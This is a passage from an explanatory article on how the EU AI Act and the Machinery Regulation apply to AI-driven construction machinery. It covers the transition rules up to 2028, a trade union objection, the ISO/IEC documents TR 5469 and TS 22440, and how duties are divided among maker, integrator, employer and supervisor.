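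The delegated act must reflect Article 14 and the AI Act's other technical requirements, as well as its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The list omits Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. On a construction site, the supervisor's training will therefore remain mainly a matter for national workplace law.

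### What applies until 2028

From 20 January 2027, section 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation will require that self-evolving machines not act outside their defined task and movement space, and that it be possible to correct them at all times. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

Manufacturers may also rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own AI standards. This option helps only once suitable standards exist, and lawmakers cited delays in preparing them as a reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

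The European Trade Union Confederation objects to the change. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, its representatives Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, with no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. They argue that standards cannot create protection that the law does not guarantee, and that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. They also fear that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could exclude AI-supported braking.

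The forklift example points to a real weakness, though not quite the one described. The Machinery Regulation does require some AI safety systems to record their decisions, but only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when an authority asks. It gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see the data.

Their complaint about a two-year gap is weaker. The same law postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in products from August 2027 to August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery before then in any case. Moving machinery to Section B creates a further gap only if the Commission is late, the Parliament or the Council blocks the delegated act, or the new requirements are weaker than the old ones.

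Lawmakers wanted to remove overlapping requirements while keeping an equivalent level of safety. A manufacturer should no longer have to assess an AI component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under machinery law, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe. The machinery amendment came at short notice and was long contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation. The Parliament adopted the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

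The case for avoiding double assessment is reasonable but somewhat overstated, because one organisation could have done both assessments anyway. Under guidance that the notified bodies approved in 2025, a machinery notified body could check the AI Act's requirements itself, without becoming a full notified body under that Act. The saving comes instead from having one set of legal requirements to follow. How that affects safety depends on a delegated act that the Commission has yet to adopt.

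The new requirements will normally apply only to machines placed on the market after they take effect. A driverless roller sold in July 2028 could work for many years without meeting them, unless somebody substantially modifies it.

### Technical documents on AI in safety functions

Engineers already have some international guidance. ISO/IEC (2024) published the technical report TR 5469 on AI and functional safety in January 2024, and it is still current. ISO/IEC list three uses of AI in its scope, each of which could occur on the invented site:

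- AI inside a safety function, such as the rollers' person detector
- conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, such as a fixed-rule monitor checking a learned planner
- AI used to design safety functions, such as a language model that helps write the monitor's code

As a technical report, TR 5469 describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. Part 1 of a planned technical specification, TS 22440, will set requirements for the same three uses and is meant to accompany existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's project notice *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period on the ISO/IEC committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Neither TR 5469 nor TS 22440 is a harmonised standard, so following them would not by itself create a presumption of conformity. Buyers can still use them to question suppliers,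 especially about what happens when the AI is wrong.

### Maker, integrator, employer and supervisor

| Role | Main responsibility | Example on the invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Roller maker | A safe individual machine, with instructions that explain the remaining risks | Brakes, person detection, stopping when the signal is lost |
| Integrator | Risk assessment and declaration for the whole fleet | Ramp gaps, giving-way rules, a stop that reaches all six rollers |
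| Site employer | Safe use of the fleet under national law | Fences, training, enough supervisors, rescue practice |
| Supervisor | Supervising as trained and instructed | Responding to alerts, checking the fill before a restart |

A contractor that connects the rollers itself is both integrator and employer. It has to answer to market surveillance authorities for the fleet's design and to workplace inspectors for its use. Assigning the two roles to different people in the firm would help, because a site manager under pressure to finish the fill should not also decide whether a shorter gap on the ramp is safe.

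The supervisor has the least control over the design. The Regulation places its duties on manufacturers, importers, distributors and their representatives, and its penalties apply when these businesses infringe it. A supervisor may have duties as an employee under national law, but the manufacturer cannot use them to excuse a poor design. Section 1.2.1 requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations. If a tired supervisor restarts the third roller instead of the fourth and injures a mechanic, investigators should ask whether the screen clearly identified each roller and why the scanner did not block the start.
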